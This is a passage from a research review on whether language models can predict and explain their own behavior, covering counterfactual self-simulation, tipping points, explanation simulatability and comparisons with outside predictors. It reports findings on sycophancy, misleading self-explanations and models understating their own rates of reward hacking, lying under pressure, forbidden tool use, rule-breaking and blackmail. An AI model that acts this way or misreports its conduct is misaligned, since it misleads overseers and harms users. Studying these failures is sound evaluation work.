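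Ackerman found that models changed their answers more often when they were initially unsure. This counts against reading even these results as accurate self-prediction, because a model should find it easiest to predict, and therefore avoid, an answer it is sure of. The models may have changed some answers simply because they were unsure of them and were told they were wrong.

In a second game, Ackerman let models pass hard questions to a teammate, which tests whether they know when they will be right. The models that did well at this did not always do well at the Second Chance Game. This is a reason to treat the ability Shi and colleagues tested as separate from self-prediction.

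### Answering as if it had not seen something

In the Second Chance Game, the model has to work out what it would have said before anyone told it that it was wrong. The same difficulty arises whenever a tester asks about removing something from the observation. If the tester asks whether the assistant would have referred the woman without the nurse's remark, the assistant has already read the remark, which can influence its answer. Questions about adding a fact to the kidney chart are easier because the model only has to take one more thing into account.

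Brian Christian and Matan Mazor measured this problem in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 65 scenarios that call for a yes/no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. Each scenario came in eight versions, which combined two genders with four races, for a total of 520 prompts. A ninth version of each scenario left out race and gender and used "they". The answer to that version is what the model decides when it truly doesn't know the person's race or gender.

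Christian and Mazor compared answers in logits. A logit is the raw score that a language model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

At a logit difference of 0, yes and no are equally likely. At 1, yes is about 2.7 times as likely as no, and at 2.2 it is about nine times as likely. The table gives the average distance, in logits, between a model's answer when the prompt included the person's race and gender and its answer when the prompt did not.

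| Instruction to the model that saw race and gender | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, beyond answering yes or no | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Consider only a version without race and gender, placed after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Say what you would have decided if you had not known | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The last instruction, which asks for a counterfactual self-prediction, produced the worst results. For Qwen, a distance of 1.34 logits changes the odds of a yes by a factor of about 4, and a distance of 5.46 by a factor of about 235. For GPT-4.1, the factor rises from about 47 to more than 10,000. Both models would have predicted their uninformed answers better by ignoring the "if" and deciding the case as given. This is the reverse of the usual problem with "suppose", which is that a model can pass by ignoring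 the hypothetical.

The practical effect is smaller than these factors suggest. A move from 5 logits to 14 raises the probability of a yes from 99.3 percent to nearly 100, which would not change any decision. The averages show how far the answers moved but not how many decisions flipped. Still, some of the movement was in a direction that matters, because both models became much more likely to say yes when asked what they would have decided without knowing, especially in scenarios where the uninformed answer was no.

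The mention of race and gender in the question may have caused part of this, for example by making the models less likely to turn anyone down. The tester could check this by adding the same sentence to the version without race and gender. The models also had to answer in one word, so we don't know how well they would have done with time to reason.

A model can become fairer under such instructions and still predict itself badly. For example, a model that said yes to everyone would treat all groups alike but be wrong about every case it would have refused. When the models considered only the redacted version, neither race nor gender had a significant overall effect on their answers, but the answers were far from the uninformed ones. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 normally favored male applicants by 0.67 logits, but when asked what it would have decided without knowing, it favored female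 applicants by 1.95 logits.

### Letting the model ask a copy of itself

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sent a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returned the copy's answer. The models sometimes used it without further encouragement. When told to say what they would have decided without knowing race and gender, GPT-4.1 called the tool 35 percent of the time and Qwen 8 percent. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 called it 24 percent of the time and Qwen 30 percent.

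GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these calls, but it left gendered pronouns in 18 percent of them under the first instruction and 33 percent under the second. Qwen left gendered pronouns in well over half. Sometimes a model left out the question, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation. Christian and Mazor therefore also supplied the answers of copies that had received correctly redacted prompts. Both models nearly always adopted the copy's answer. Their final answers were closer to the uninformed ones than under any other method, and they no longer significantly favored any group.

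A model that can call itself can run the edited prompt, as the tester does in the last step of the test, and report the result instead of predicting it. This is a good way to make a decision without some piece of information, but a high score obtained this way shows only that the model can edit a prompt and report an answer. A tester who wants to study self-prediction in an AI agent with internet or programming tools therefore has to make sure that the agent cannot call itself.

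A similar experiment shows that a model may have the right answer and not give it. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes between two people and asked two models which side they took, varying which side was the user's. Both models strongly favored the user, by an average of 16 logits for Qwen and 9 for GPT-4.1. They still favored the user significantly when the user asked them to answer as if they didn't know which side was the user's. Each model then saw the verdict of a copy of itself that did not know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when it favored the user and 76 percent when it did not.

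Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that the models sometimes knowingly sided with the user. A milder explanation is that the models treated the verdict as one opinion to weigh against their own. Under either explanation, a model's wrong answer about what it would have said does not prove that it had no way of knowing.

### Hindsight bias and newer models

People have similar trouble. Once they know how something turned out, they can't accurately reconstruct what they would have expected. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Christian and Mazor cite research in which the bias persisted even when experimenters told people to overcome it or rewarded them for pretending not to know.

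The comparison with hindsight bias is imperfect. People with hindsight bias typically correct too little, so their reconstructed estimate falls somewhere between what they thought before and what they think now. A model that only undercorrected would end up no further from its uninformed answer than if it had not corrected at all. Qwen and GPT-4.1 ended up much further away, so they must have overcorrected or responded to something else in the question.

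Newer models show a pattern more like the human one when the knowledge comes from their training. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended and others afterwards. If the models could follow the instruction, they should have forecast both groups equally well. They did better on the events they could have read about, and the instruction removed only 48 percent of the difference.

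Having the models write out their reasoning did not solve the problem. About 98 to 99 percent of their reasoning did not refer to anything after the cutoff, but their forecasts still benefited from what they knew about later events. The remaining difference was larger for models trained specifically to reason than for the others.

The two groups of questions might differ in difficulty, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions about events in late 2024. They scored forecasts by average squared error. Always answering 50 percent would give an error of 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on later events that neither could have known about. Other researchers have found similar leaks in financial decisions, and *HindsightBench* (2026)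 proposes a way to measure them and reports results for 15 models.

These experiments concern facts that a model learned in training, which a tester cannot remove to see what the model would otherwise have said. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested eleven leading current models on information that a tester can remove. They gave each model factual questions along with an answer suggested by the user, and had it end each reply by naming any supplied information that its answer depended on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer but repeated it at most once in those four runs.

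Nine of the eleven models named the suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of the cases where it had been influential. GPT-5 mini named it in 71 percent of those cases, but also in 65 percent of the cases where it had made no difference. GPT-5.5 did better, naming it in 55 percent of the first group and 23 percent of the second. Zhou and colleagues average the share of influential suggestions that a model names and the share of other suggestions that it correctly leaves out. Guessing would score 0.50 on this measure, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

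The standard instruction did not explain that "depended on" meant the answer would have been different without the suggestion, so some models may have read it as a request for sources. Zhou and colleagues stated the counterfactual meaning explicitly to several open models, but this did not help.

A model may do poorly on questions about what it would do without a piece of information because it predicts itself badly or because it can't ignore the information. To find out which, the tester can ask for the same prediction in two contexts. In the first, the model sees the kidney chart without the nurse's remark and predicts whether its reply would end in a vowel. In the second, it sees the full chart and predicts whether its reply would have ended in a vowel without the remark. The tester checks both predictions against the model's actual replies to the chart without the remark. If the model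 is right in the first context and wrong in the second, it can predict its own reply but can't ignore the remark.

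## Asking the model for its reasons or its tipping point

In the tests so far, the tester chooses an edit and the model predicts what it would do. A tester can also let the model choose the edit, by asking for the smallest change to the kidney chart that would have led it to refer the woman. Or the tester can ask the model to explain its choice, and see whether someone who reads the explanation can predict the model's choice on a different chart. Either way, the tester checks the result by running the edited chart in a fresh context.

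### The smallest change that reverses the choice

Suppose the model refers the woman in 10 percent of runs at a creatinine of 0.9, 20 percent at 1.0, 45 percent at 1.1, 65 percent at 1.2 and 80 percent at 1.3. Referral becomes its most common choice at 1.2. When asked what level would have been enough to change its choice, the model would be wrong to answer 1.0. An answer of 4.0 would be correct, but it is so far past the tipping point that the tester would learn almost nothing from it.

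Finding the true tipping point is harder when several features can change at once. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) solves this with small tables that contain every combination of a few features. One table lists 1,936 imaginary patients who differ in age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the model predicts whether each has heart disease. In the second, the model predicts from age and education whether a person earns more than $50,000, and in the third, it predicts from a house's area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether it costs more than $1.5 million. Once a model has answered for every row, the tester can look up the nearest row with the opposite answer.

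"Nearest" needs a measure of distance. They divided the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaged over the p features:

d = (1/p) × Σ |new value − old value| / range

In an invented example, a house has 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, 2 floors and 3,000 square feet, and the smallest change that would push the model's answer above $1.5 million is 2,000 more square feet. Areas in the table run from 500 to 10,000, so this change has a distance of (2,000/9,500)/4, or 0.05. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the table, with 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors and 10,000 square feet, the distance is 0.64. That proposal also pushes the answer above $1.5 million, but its distance is 0.59 more than the minimum.

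Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, were asked to revise each row so that their answer would have been the opposite. In separate runs, they were asked for the smallest such revision and told how distance would be measured. The table averages the results across the models. The overshoot figures cover only the revisions that worked.

| Table | Any revision: answer reversed | Overshoot | Smallest revision: answer reversed | Overshoot |
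|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models could make any revision, they nearly always reversed their answer, but with changes far larger than necessary. To push a house above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the table 46 percent of the time. When the models had to make the smallest revision that would reverse their answer, most of their changes were too small to reverse it. The overshoot in the last column is low partly because small changes worked mainly on rows already close to the tipping point. No model found the smallest change in more than 32 percent of the rows of any table.

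A model with only a rough idea of its tipping point would face some trade-off of this kind, since a bigger change is more likely to alter its answer. But if it overestimated the tipping point as often as it underestimated it, a change aimed just past that point would work about half the time. Success rates of 20 to 36 percent suggest that the models overestimated how easily their answers would change, or took the request for a small change too literally.

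Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. Random variation in the answers did not cause the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income table, because 91 percent of its failed revisions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Difficulty with the arithmetic did not cause them either, since o3 picked the nearest of four rows every time and still failed on most of its smallest revisions.

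The models may not have been trying to predict themselves. None of 30 samples of written reasoning from a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters contained an attempt to predict the model's own answer to the revised question. The samples often described the tipping point as if it belonged to some other system. The researchers then gave the model six-step instructions to propose candidates, imagine seeing each in a new context and predict its own answer. Its success rate on house prices rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, so not attempting self-prediction does not fully explain this model's failure.

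All seven models are much less capable than current ones. A newer model that writes out its reasoning could do better by deciding each candidate case in turn, but the test would then measure how well the model can rerun its decision, as with direct predictions.

### When reversing the answer is too easy

Other studies have mostly measured whether a model's revision reverses its answer, without checking whether a smaller revision would also have reversed it. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models on six sets of questions. When Llama 3.3 70B revised descriptions of people to change its own judgment of their income, 67 percent of the revisions changed that judgment in a fresh context. The same model's success rate was 100 percent on the income table of Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, which gave only age and education.

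The study also shows that the results depend on whether the model answers in a fresh context. When the earlier conversation was still visible, the success rate on the income questions rose from 67 to 99 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 53 to 99 percent for Mistral Small. The models may simply have repeated the requested answer because they could see it. But on another set of yes/no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, Llama's rate fell from 90 to 77 percent when the conversation was visible.

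Grade-school math was much harder, and most models succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. In one problem, someone pours 2 pounds of jelly beans into a box, triples the weight with brownies, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans and then doubles the total. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. When asked to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, it replaced the first 2 pounds with 3, which makes the correct answer 22. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25. When it tried the revised problem afresh, it answered 26. Such failures are weak evidence about self-knowledge, because the model first has to solve an algebra problem.

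Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models from two older families to edit a movie review so that they would change their judgment of it from negative to positive, or the reverse. A second task was about whether one sentence follows from another. Across both tasks, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4 percent of the time and the largest 89 percent.

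The larger models clearly do the task better, but changing "dull" to "engaging" would reverse almost any reader's verdict, so a model can succeed without knowing anything specific to itself. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to list the words behind their verdict first and then change only those. The edits then fell more often on words that people had marked as important, but the overall success rate barely changed, from 62 percent with the plain request to 63 percent. For the largest Qwen model on movie reviews, it fell from 94 to 83 percent. An edit can therefore look more sensible to a person without explaining the model's verdict any better.

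### What a tipping point adds

Suppose a model starts referring patients at a creatinine of 1.2. If asked whether it would refer a patient at 1.3, it will correctly say yes whether it thinks its tipping point is 1.0 or 1.3. Naming the tipping point is harder to do from a general idea of how AI systems treat kidney patients, because the answer has to be correct to within a narrow range. The tester can also score the size and direction of the error. An answer of 1.6 is 0.4 too high, and an answer of 1.0 is 0.2 too low.

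Tipping points also give more information about credence. If a model names 1.2 when a miss is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, its answer implies that its credence reaches the 10 percent threshold there. Suppose it also names 1.4 when a miss is four times as bad and 1.0 when a miss is 19 times as bad. Together, its answers imply credences of about 5, 10 and 20 percent at values of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, provided it weighs the errors as instructed. The tester can find where the model's choices actually switch at the same three ratios and check whether they follow the curve it described.

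If the tester lets the model change anything on the chart, the tester can also learn from what it chooses to change. An assistant that responds to the warning flag beside the creatinine value, rather than to the value itself, might say that a higher value would have changed its decision. To check, the tester can raise the value without adding the flag, and then add the flag without raising the value. If only the flag changes the decision, the model has named the wrong cause, even though its prediction would have come true on any ordinary chart, where the two go together.

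### Explanations that a reader can use

Asking for an explanation is less direct, because the explanation may not explicitly cover any other case. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues proposed judging such explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, which is how well they let a person infer the model's answers to related questions. Earlier studies had often asked people to predict the very answer that the model had explained, which the explanation could reveal.

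In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because bacon is pork and people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

The researchers defined an explanation's precision as how often the reader's inference from it matches the model's answer to related questions, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached about 80 percent precision on yes/no questions. Explanations that people found more plausible were not more precise. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 percent, so the measure can detect explanations unrelated to the model's real answer.

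But a precision of 80 percent doesn't show how much the explanation helped. A reader who knows that GPT-4 is usually right about Morocco could predict many of its answers without any explanation.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues, whose method of taking related cases from real data tables came up earlier, correct for this by having a predictor guess twice. The predictor is another language model. It sees one case, the tested model's answer to it and a related case, and guesses the answer to the related case. It then guesses again with the explanation in view. The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

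gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent. A gain of 100 percent would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictors less accurate.

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases, a thousand from each of seven datasets. Three datasets concern medical diagnosis or prognosis, and the others cover income, employees who might quit, bank customers and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the six datasets drawn from tables, paired cases differ in at most two features. Five predictors judged each pair.

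Every model's explanations helped on average. The gain ranged from 11 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 37 percent for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, which is 35 percent of the possible improvement. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but the proprietary models showed no such trend. More reasoning made little difference.

The gain could not have reached 100 percent, because the models do not always give the same answer to the same case. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored a gain of 78 percent, while the model's explanations achieved 36 percent. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures are 91 and 35 percent. These noise ceilings leave plenty of room for better explanations.

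The gain varied widely by subject. It was 43 percent on diabetes but 6 percent on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from several small models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain there was −30 percent. Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations from two untrained models did not help predictors anticipate unusual behavior in open-ended tasks.

The score also depends on which predictor reads the explanations. The weakest improved by 12 percentage points and the strongest by 5. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the same pattern on general-knowledge questions, where a weaker AI judge gained about 30 points from explanations and a stronger one about 15. Explanations also helped human readers. Judges in the study could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from judges guessing more often.

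Part of the gain may also have nothing to do with how well a model reports its reasons. Without explanations, the predictors expected too many changes. When the tested model had given the same answer to both cases, they wrongly predicted a different one 17 to 39 percent of the time, depending on the predictor. With explanations, this fell to between 12 and 20 percent. A firm argument for the original answer might reduce these errors even if it didn't include the model's actual reasons.

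### Explanations that mislead

Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors read it and then guess wrong. This happened in about 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, with the smallest Qwen model at 15 percent and GPT-5.2 at about 8 percent. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway. In others, the tested model may have given an answer it would rarely repeat.

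In one example, researchers gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing against a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into people outside the vehicle. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

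The stated principle applies equally to both versions, so it can't explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same pair of choices after giving a similar principle. But each model answered each version only once. If GPT-5.2 swerves in about half of its runs regardless of gender, it would give this pair of answers by chance about a quarter of the time. Thirty runs of each version would show whether gender matters. If GPT-5.2 swerved far more often when the pedestrians were men, its explanation would have left out a factor in its choices. If it swerved about half the time in both versions, its explanation would have wrongly presented a nearly random choice as a matter of principle.

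In the income questions, explanations misled more often when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This is evidence against the idea that models hide their reliance on gender or race in particular. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter for the task.

### What an explanation adds

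An explanation can separate belief from preference when a single prediction can't. Suppose two assistants decline to refer the woman, and both correctly predict that they would refer her at a creatinine of 1.3. One says she is very unlikely to have kidney disease. The other says she may well have it, but that an early diagnosis wouldn't help her enough to justify the test. A reader would expect new evidence of disease, such as protein in the urine, to affect the first assistant's decision more, and being told that a missed case is more harmful to affect the second's more. The tester can check this by making each change to the case and giving it to both assistants.

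An explanation also implies how the model should answer on many other charts, including ones the tester thinks of later. If the explanation is that the model relied on the patient's kidney function, its referrals should respond to every finding that bears on kidney function, as they would if they all depended on a single credence.

A model's explanations can be useful even if it cannot correctly state its tipping point. From "Her creatinine is normal", a reader can infer that a higher value would make referral more likely, but not how high it would have to be. This may be part of why explanations helped predictors in one study while models in the other failed to find their own tipping points, though the two studies tested different models.

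### A model's own explanation against another model's

A good explanation of why an employee might quit could help a reader predict any sensible model's answers. To test whether the source of the explanation matters, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a different family's model that had given the same answer to the same case. The table shows the normalized gain for the top three models in each family.

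| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than another model's did. The differences are too consistent to be chance, but they are small. Predictors kept between 88 and 95 percent of the gain when given another model's explanations, so most of the benefit was not specific to the model that wrote the explanations. Using the model's own explanations added at most about one correct prediction in a hundred.

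One pair of explanations shows where the remaining difference can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been at the company for less than three years, while Sonnet stressed her low salary in an entry-level job. In the related case, she had stayed longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly guessed each model's answer in the related case when they read that model's explanation, and guessed wrong when they read the other model's.

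This is good evidence that explanations carry some information about the particular model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also take the advantage as a sign of privileged access, but that would require an advantage over an equally informed outsider. Sonnet, the outsider here, had not seen any of GPT-5.2's other decisions. It was also asked to explain its own answer, which happened to match GPT-5.2's, rather than to explain GPT-5.2.

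The models also wrote their explanations in the same reply as their answers, and in a random half of cases the explanation came first. In those cases, the model may have based its answer on the explanation it had just written. Hidden reasoning could also help, since a model can draw on it when it explains itself. Hidden reasoning can't account for the whole advantage, because GPT-5.2's own explanations still beat Sonnet's by 8.9 points when GPT-5.2's reasoning was turned off. But the Gemma models, which do no separate reasoning, had the smallest advantage of the five families.

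A fairer comparison would give Sonnet a few hundred of GPT-5.2's past decisions about employees and ask it to explain why GPT-5.2 expected this employee to leave. If predictors still did better with GPT-5.2's explanation than with Sonnet's, the case for privileged access would be much stronger.

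## Comparing the model's predictions with an outsider's guess

Suppose a tester makes 100 edits to patient charts, and 20 of them change the assistant's most common choice. Anyone who always answers "no change" will be right about 80 of them. If the assistant predicts 82 correctly, it has gained only 2 of the 20 points that it could have gained over that baseline, or a tenth of the possible improvement:

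(82 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0.1

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked 18 models nine kinds of question about their own behavior, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. From each model's score, they subtracted the score of a simple rule. For most of the questions, the rule gives the model's most common answer or average rate, regardless of the particular case. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, beat the rule by 0.147 on average. Zeng and colleagues compare this with a maximum of 1, which is too harsh, because no model can beat a rule that scores 0.80 by more than 0.20. Their method would give the assistant described above a score of 0.02.

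When the researchers added a short misleading statement to a math problem, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from the correct 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10. Both models were shown the edit but wrongly predicted that their answer would stay the same.

### Scores that separate different mistakes

The assistant could score 82 by catching 6 of the 20 changes and correctly answering "no change" for 76 of the other 80 edits. A second assistant might catch 16 of the 20 changes and get 60 of the other 80 edits right. Its score of 76 is lower than the 80 it would get by always answering "no change", but it is much better than the first assistant at finding the edits that matter.

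The tester can show this by scoring each class separately. The first assistant correctly predicts 30 percent of the changes and 95 percent of the cases with no change, an average of 62.5 percent. The second correctly predicts 80 percent of the changes and 75 percent of the cases with no change, an average of 77.5 percent. Always answering "no change" gives an average of 50 percent.

Predictions of rates need other scores. The tester can group similar situations into conditions, such as "diabetic patients over 60", measure the referral rate in each, and correlate the predicted rates with the measured ones. A high correlation doesn't show that the predicted rates are at the right level. If the assistant refers 40, 60 and 80 percent of patients in three conditions and predicts 10, 20 and 30 percent, the correlation is 1, although the predictions are 40 points too low on average. The tester therefore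 also has to check calibration, which is how well the predicted levels match the real ones. The average signed error shows whether the model tends to predict too high or too low. The average absolute error shows how far off it typically is, since errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

### Noise ceilings

Self-predictions have a noise ceiling, just as explanations do. If the assistant refers a patient in 80 percent of runs and the tester checks each prediction against a single run, the best possible prediction is right 80 percent of the time.

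For correlations, the tester can estimate the noise ceiling by splitting the runs of each condition into two halves and correlating the two sets of rates. Suppose the result is r = 0.6. Each half contains half the data, so the tester corrects for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which gives a reliability of 0.75. The noise ceiling is the square root of the reliability, here 0.87. This result comes from test theory, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies it to human ratings. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) also divides the squared correlation by the reliability to find what share of the predictable variation a method captures. A method with a correlation of 0.43 reaches half the ceiling but captures only a quarter of the predictable variation.

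Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked each model 300 questions about its habits, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The correlation between self-descriptions and ratings averaged only 0.09. Noise in the ratings put a ceiling on the correlations, but the ceilings ranged from 0.55 to 0.78, so noise can't explain most of the gap. For caution, which people rated most consistently, the correlation was −0.14. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness, but with only 25 models even that could be chance.

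The results may also depend on who rates the behavior. For how well models engage with and adapt to a request, their self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's. A tester who relies on AI judges to score open-ended behavior could therefore overestimate how well models know themselves.

### Four ways to leave the model out

Blandfort and Pawar compared self-predictions with a much wider set of outside guesses. Five of their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, general knowledge, giving up a correct answer when a user objects, lying under pressure, and reward hacking, which here meant picking an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points. The other four gave models tools and measured whether they:

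- used a forbidden tool under pressure
- broke an airline's rules for a demanding customer
- passed that customer to a human
- resorted to blackmail, leaking or letting someone die to protect a goal

Between June and August 2026, they tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.7-Plus, along with three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning, so there are twelve entries.

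Their fifteen prediction methods differ in what the predictor sees and whom the question is about. Four controls test whether a prediction depends on the model itself. On the kidney charts, they would work like this:

- Ask the assistant how often capable AI agents in general would refer these patients.
- Ask other models how often they themselves would refer them, and average the answers.
- Run other models on the charts and average their actual referral rates.
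- Show an outside analyst the assistant's referral rates for other groups of patients, and have it predict the rest. Blandfort and Pawar used Claude Sonnet 4 as the analyst.

The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

| What the predictor has | Model about itself | Same model about AI agents in general | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models about themselves) |
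| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 (analyst) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models about themselves) |
| Other models' measured behavior | not applicable | not applicable | 0.53 (average of their rates) |

Predictions improved with more information, but not with asking the model about itself. Even with the exact items, self-predictions typically reached only 27 percent of the noise ceiling. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance, and its 95 percent interval allows an advantage of at most 0.03 for asking about the model itself.

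The 0.35 for other models' answers is somewhat too high as a measure of what outsiders know, because averaging several answers removes some of their individual errors. In a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers against its own behavior and then against each other model's. The correlation was 0.27 for the model's own behavior and 0.25 for the other models'. The analyst might also have done better because it was a more capable reader. To check this, the researchers had six models read their own records and each other's. The models predicted about equally well from both, at 0.24 from their own records and 0.25 from the others'.

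The question about AI agents in general may not be truly general, because its description of the situation still addressed the model as "you". The model might have worked out its own behavior and attributed it to AI agents. Rewriting the description in the third person made no clear difference when the model saw the exact items, but those items still put the model in the situation. In another check, models predicted how well a different, named model would answer general knowledge questions. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with their own accuracy and only 0.21 with the named model's. A model asked about others may therefore partly work out its own answer, which would make the general question a less reliable control. That still wouldn't show self-knowledge, because the models' predictions about themselves fitted other models almost as well.

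The best evidence that self-predictions contain something more specific comes from testing what they add when the tester already knows how other models behave. When the models saw the exact items, their self-predictions had a partial correlation of 0.12 with their behavior, mostly on demographic bias and giving in to users. This is small but unlikely to be chance. It could reflect self-knowledge, or the models may simply have read the items carefully and noticed things that the average of other models misses.

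Blandfort and Pawar also ran each model on invented scenarios that resembled the real ones. The model's behavior in these runs predicted its real behavior with a correlation of only 0.14. For blackmail and similar acts the correlation was 0.56, the highest of any method, but it fell to 0.27 when the scenario writer saw the real test items. In that case, the writer copied the format of an email inbox but not the pressure that led models to misbehave. A scenario can therefore resemble the real one and still be a poor predictor of what the model will do in it.

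### How much there was to know

Because self-knowledge can show only where models differ, Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's predictable behavior is its own with

share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56.

The share was about 0.04 on general knowledge, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, and about 0.10 on reward hacking. Failing to beat outsiders on these two evaluations is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge. The share was much higher for forbidden tools (0.62), handing customers to a human (0.69), demographic bias (0.76) and breaking airline rules (0.97). These figures are upper limits, since some differences between models may be impossible for any model to report, and they depend on which models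 the tester compares.

The airline results offered the best chance of detecting self-knowledge. Models that saw the exact items predicted their behavior better when asked about themselves than about AI agents in general, with correlations of 0.11 versus −0.09 for breaking rules and 0.22 versus 0.02 for handing customers over. But other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior about as well or better, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.21. Each correlation is based on only seven conditions, so it could easily have come out quite differently.

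### Understating one's own bad behavior

Asking about "you" changed the models' predictions, mostly by lowering them when the behavior was bad. The table shows the average error in percentage points when models had only a description of the situation. A negative number means the models predicted less of the behavior than testers measured.

| Behavior | About itself | About AI agents in general | Difference |
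|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Breaking airline rules | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Using a forbidden tool | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Blackmail and similar acts | −33 | −17 | −17 |

Across the six behaviors, models predicted rates about 15 points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. When they could see the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On general knowledge, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves than for others. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, although they had predicted in advance that models would understate their own rates.

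Asking models about AI agents in general, rather than about themselves, removes most of the tendency to understate, but it doesn't make a typical prediction more accurate. Over all nine evaluations, the average absolute error was 27 points for the general question and 25 points for the question about the model itself. On reward hacking, the models' predictions about themselves were almost right on average, while their predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points too high.

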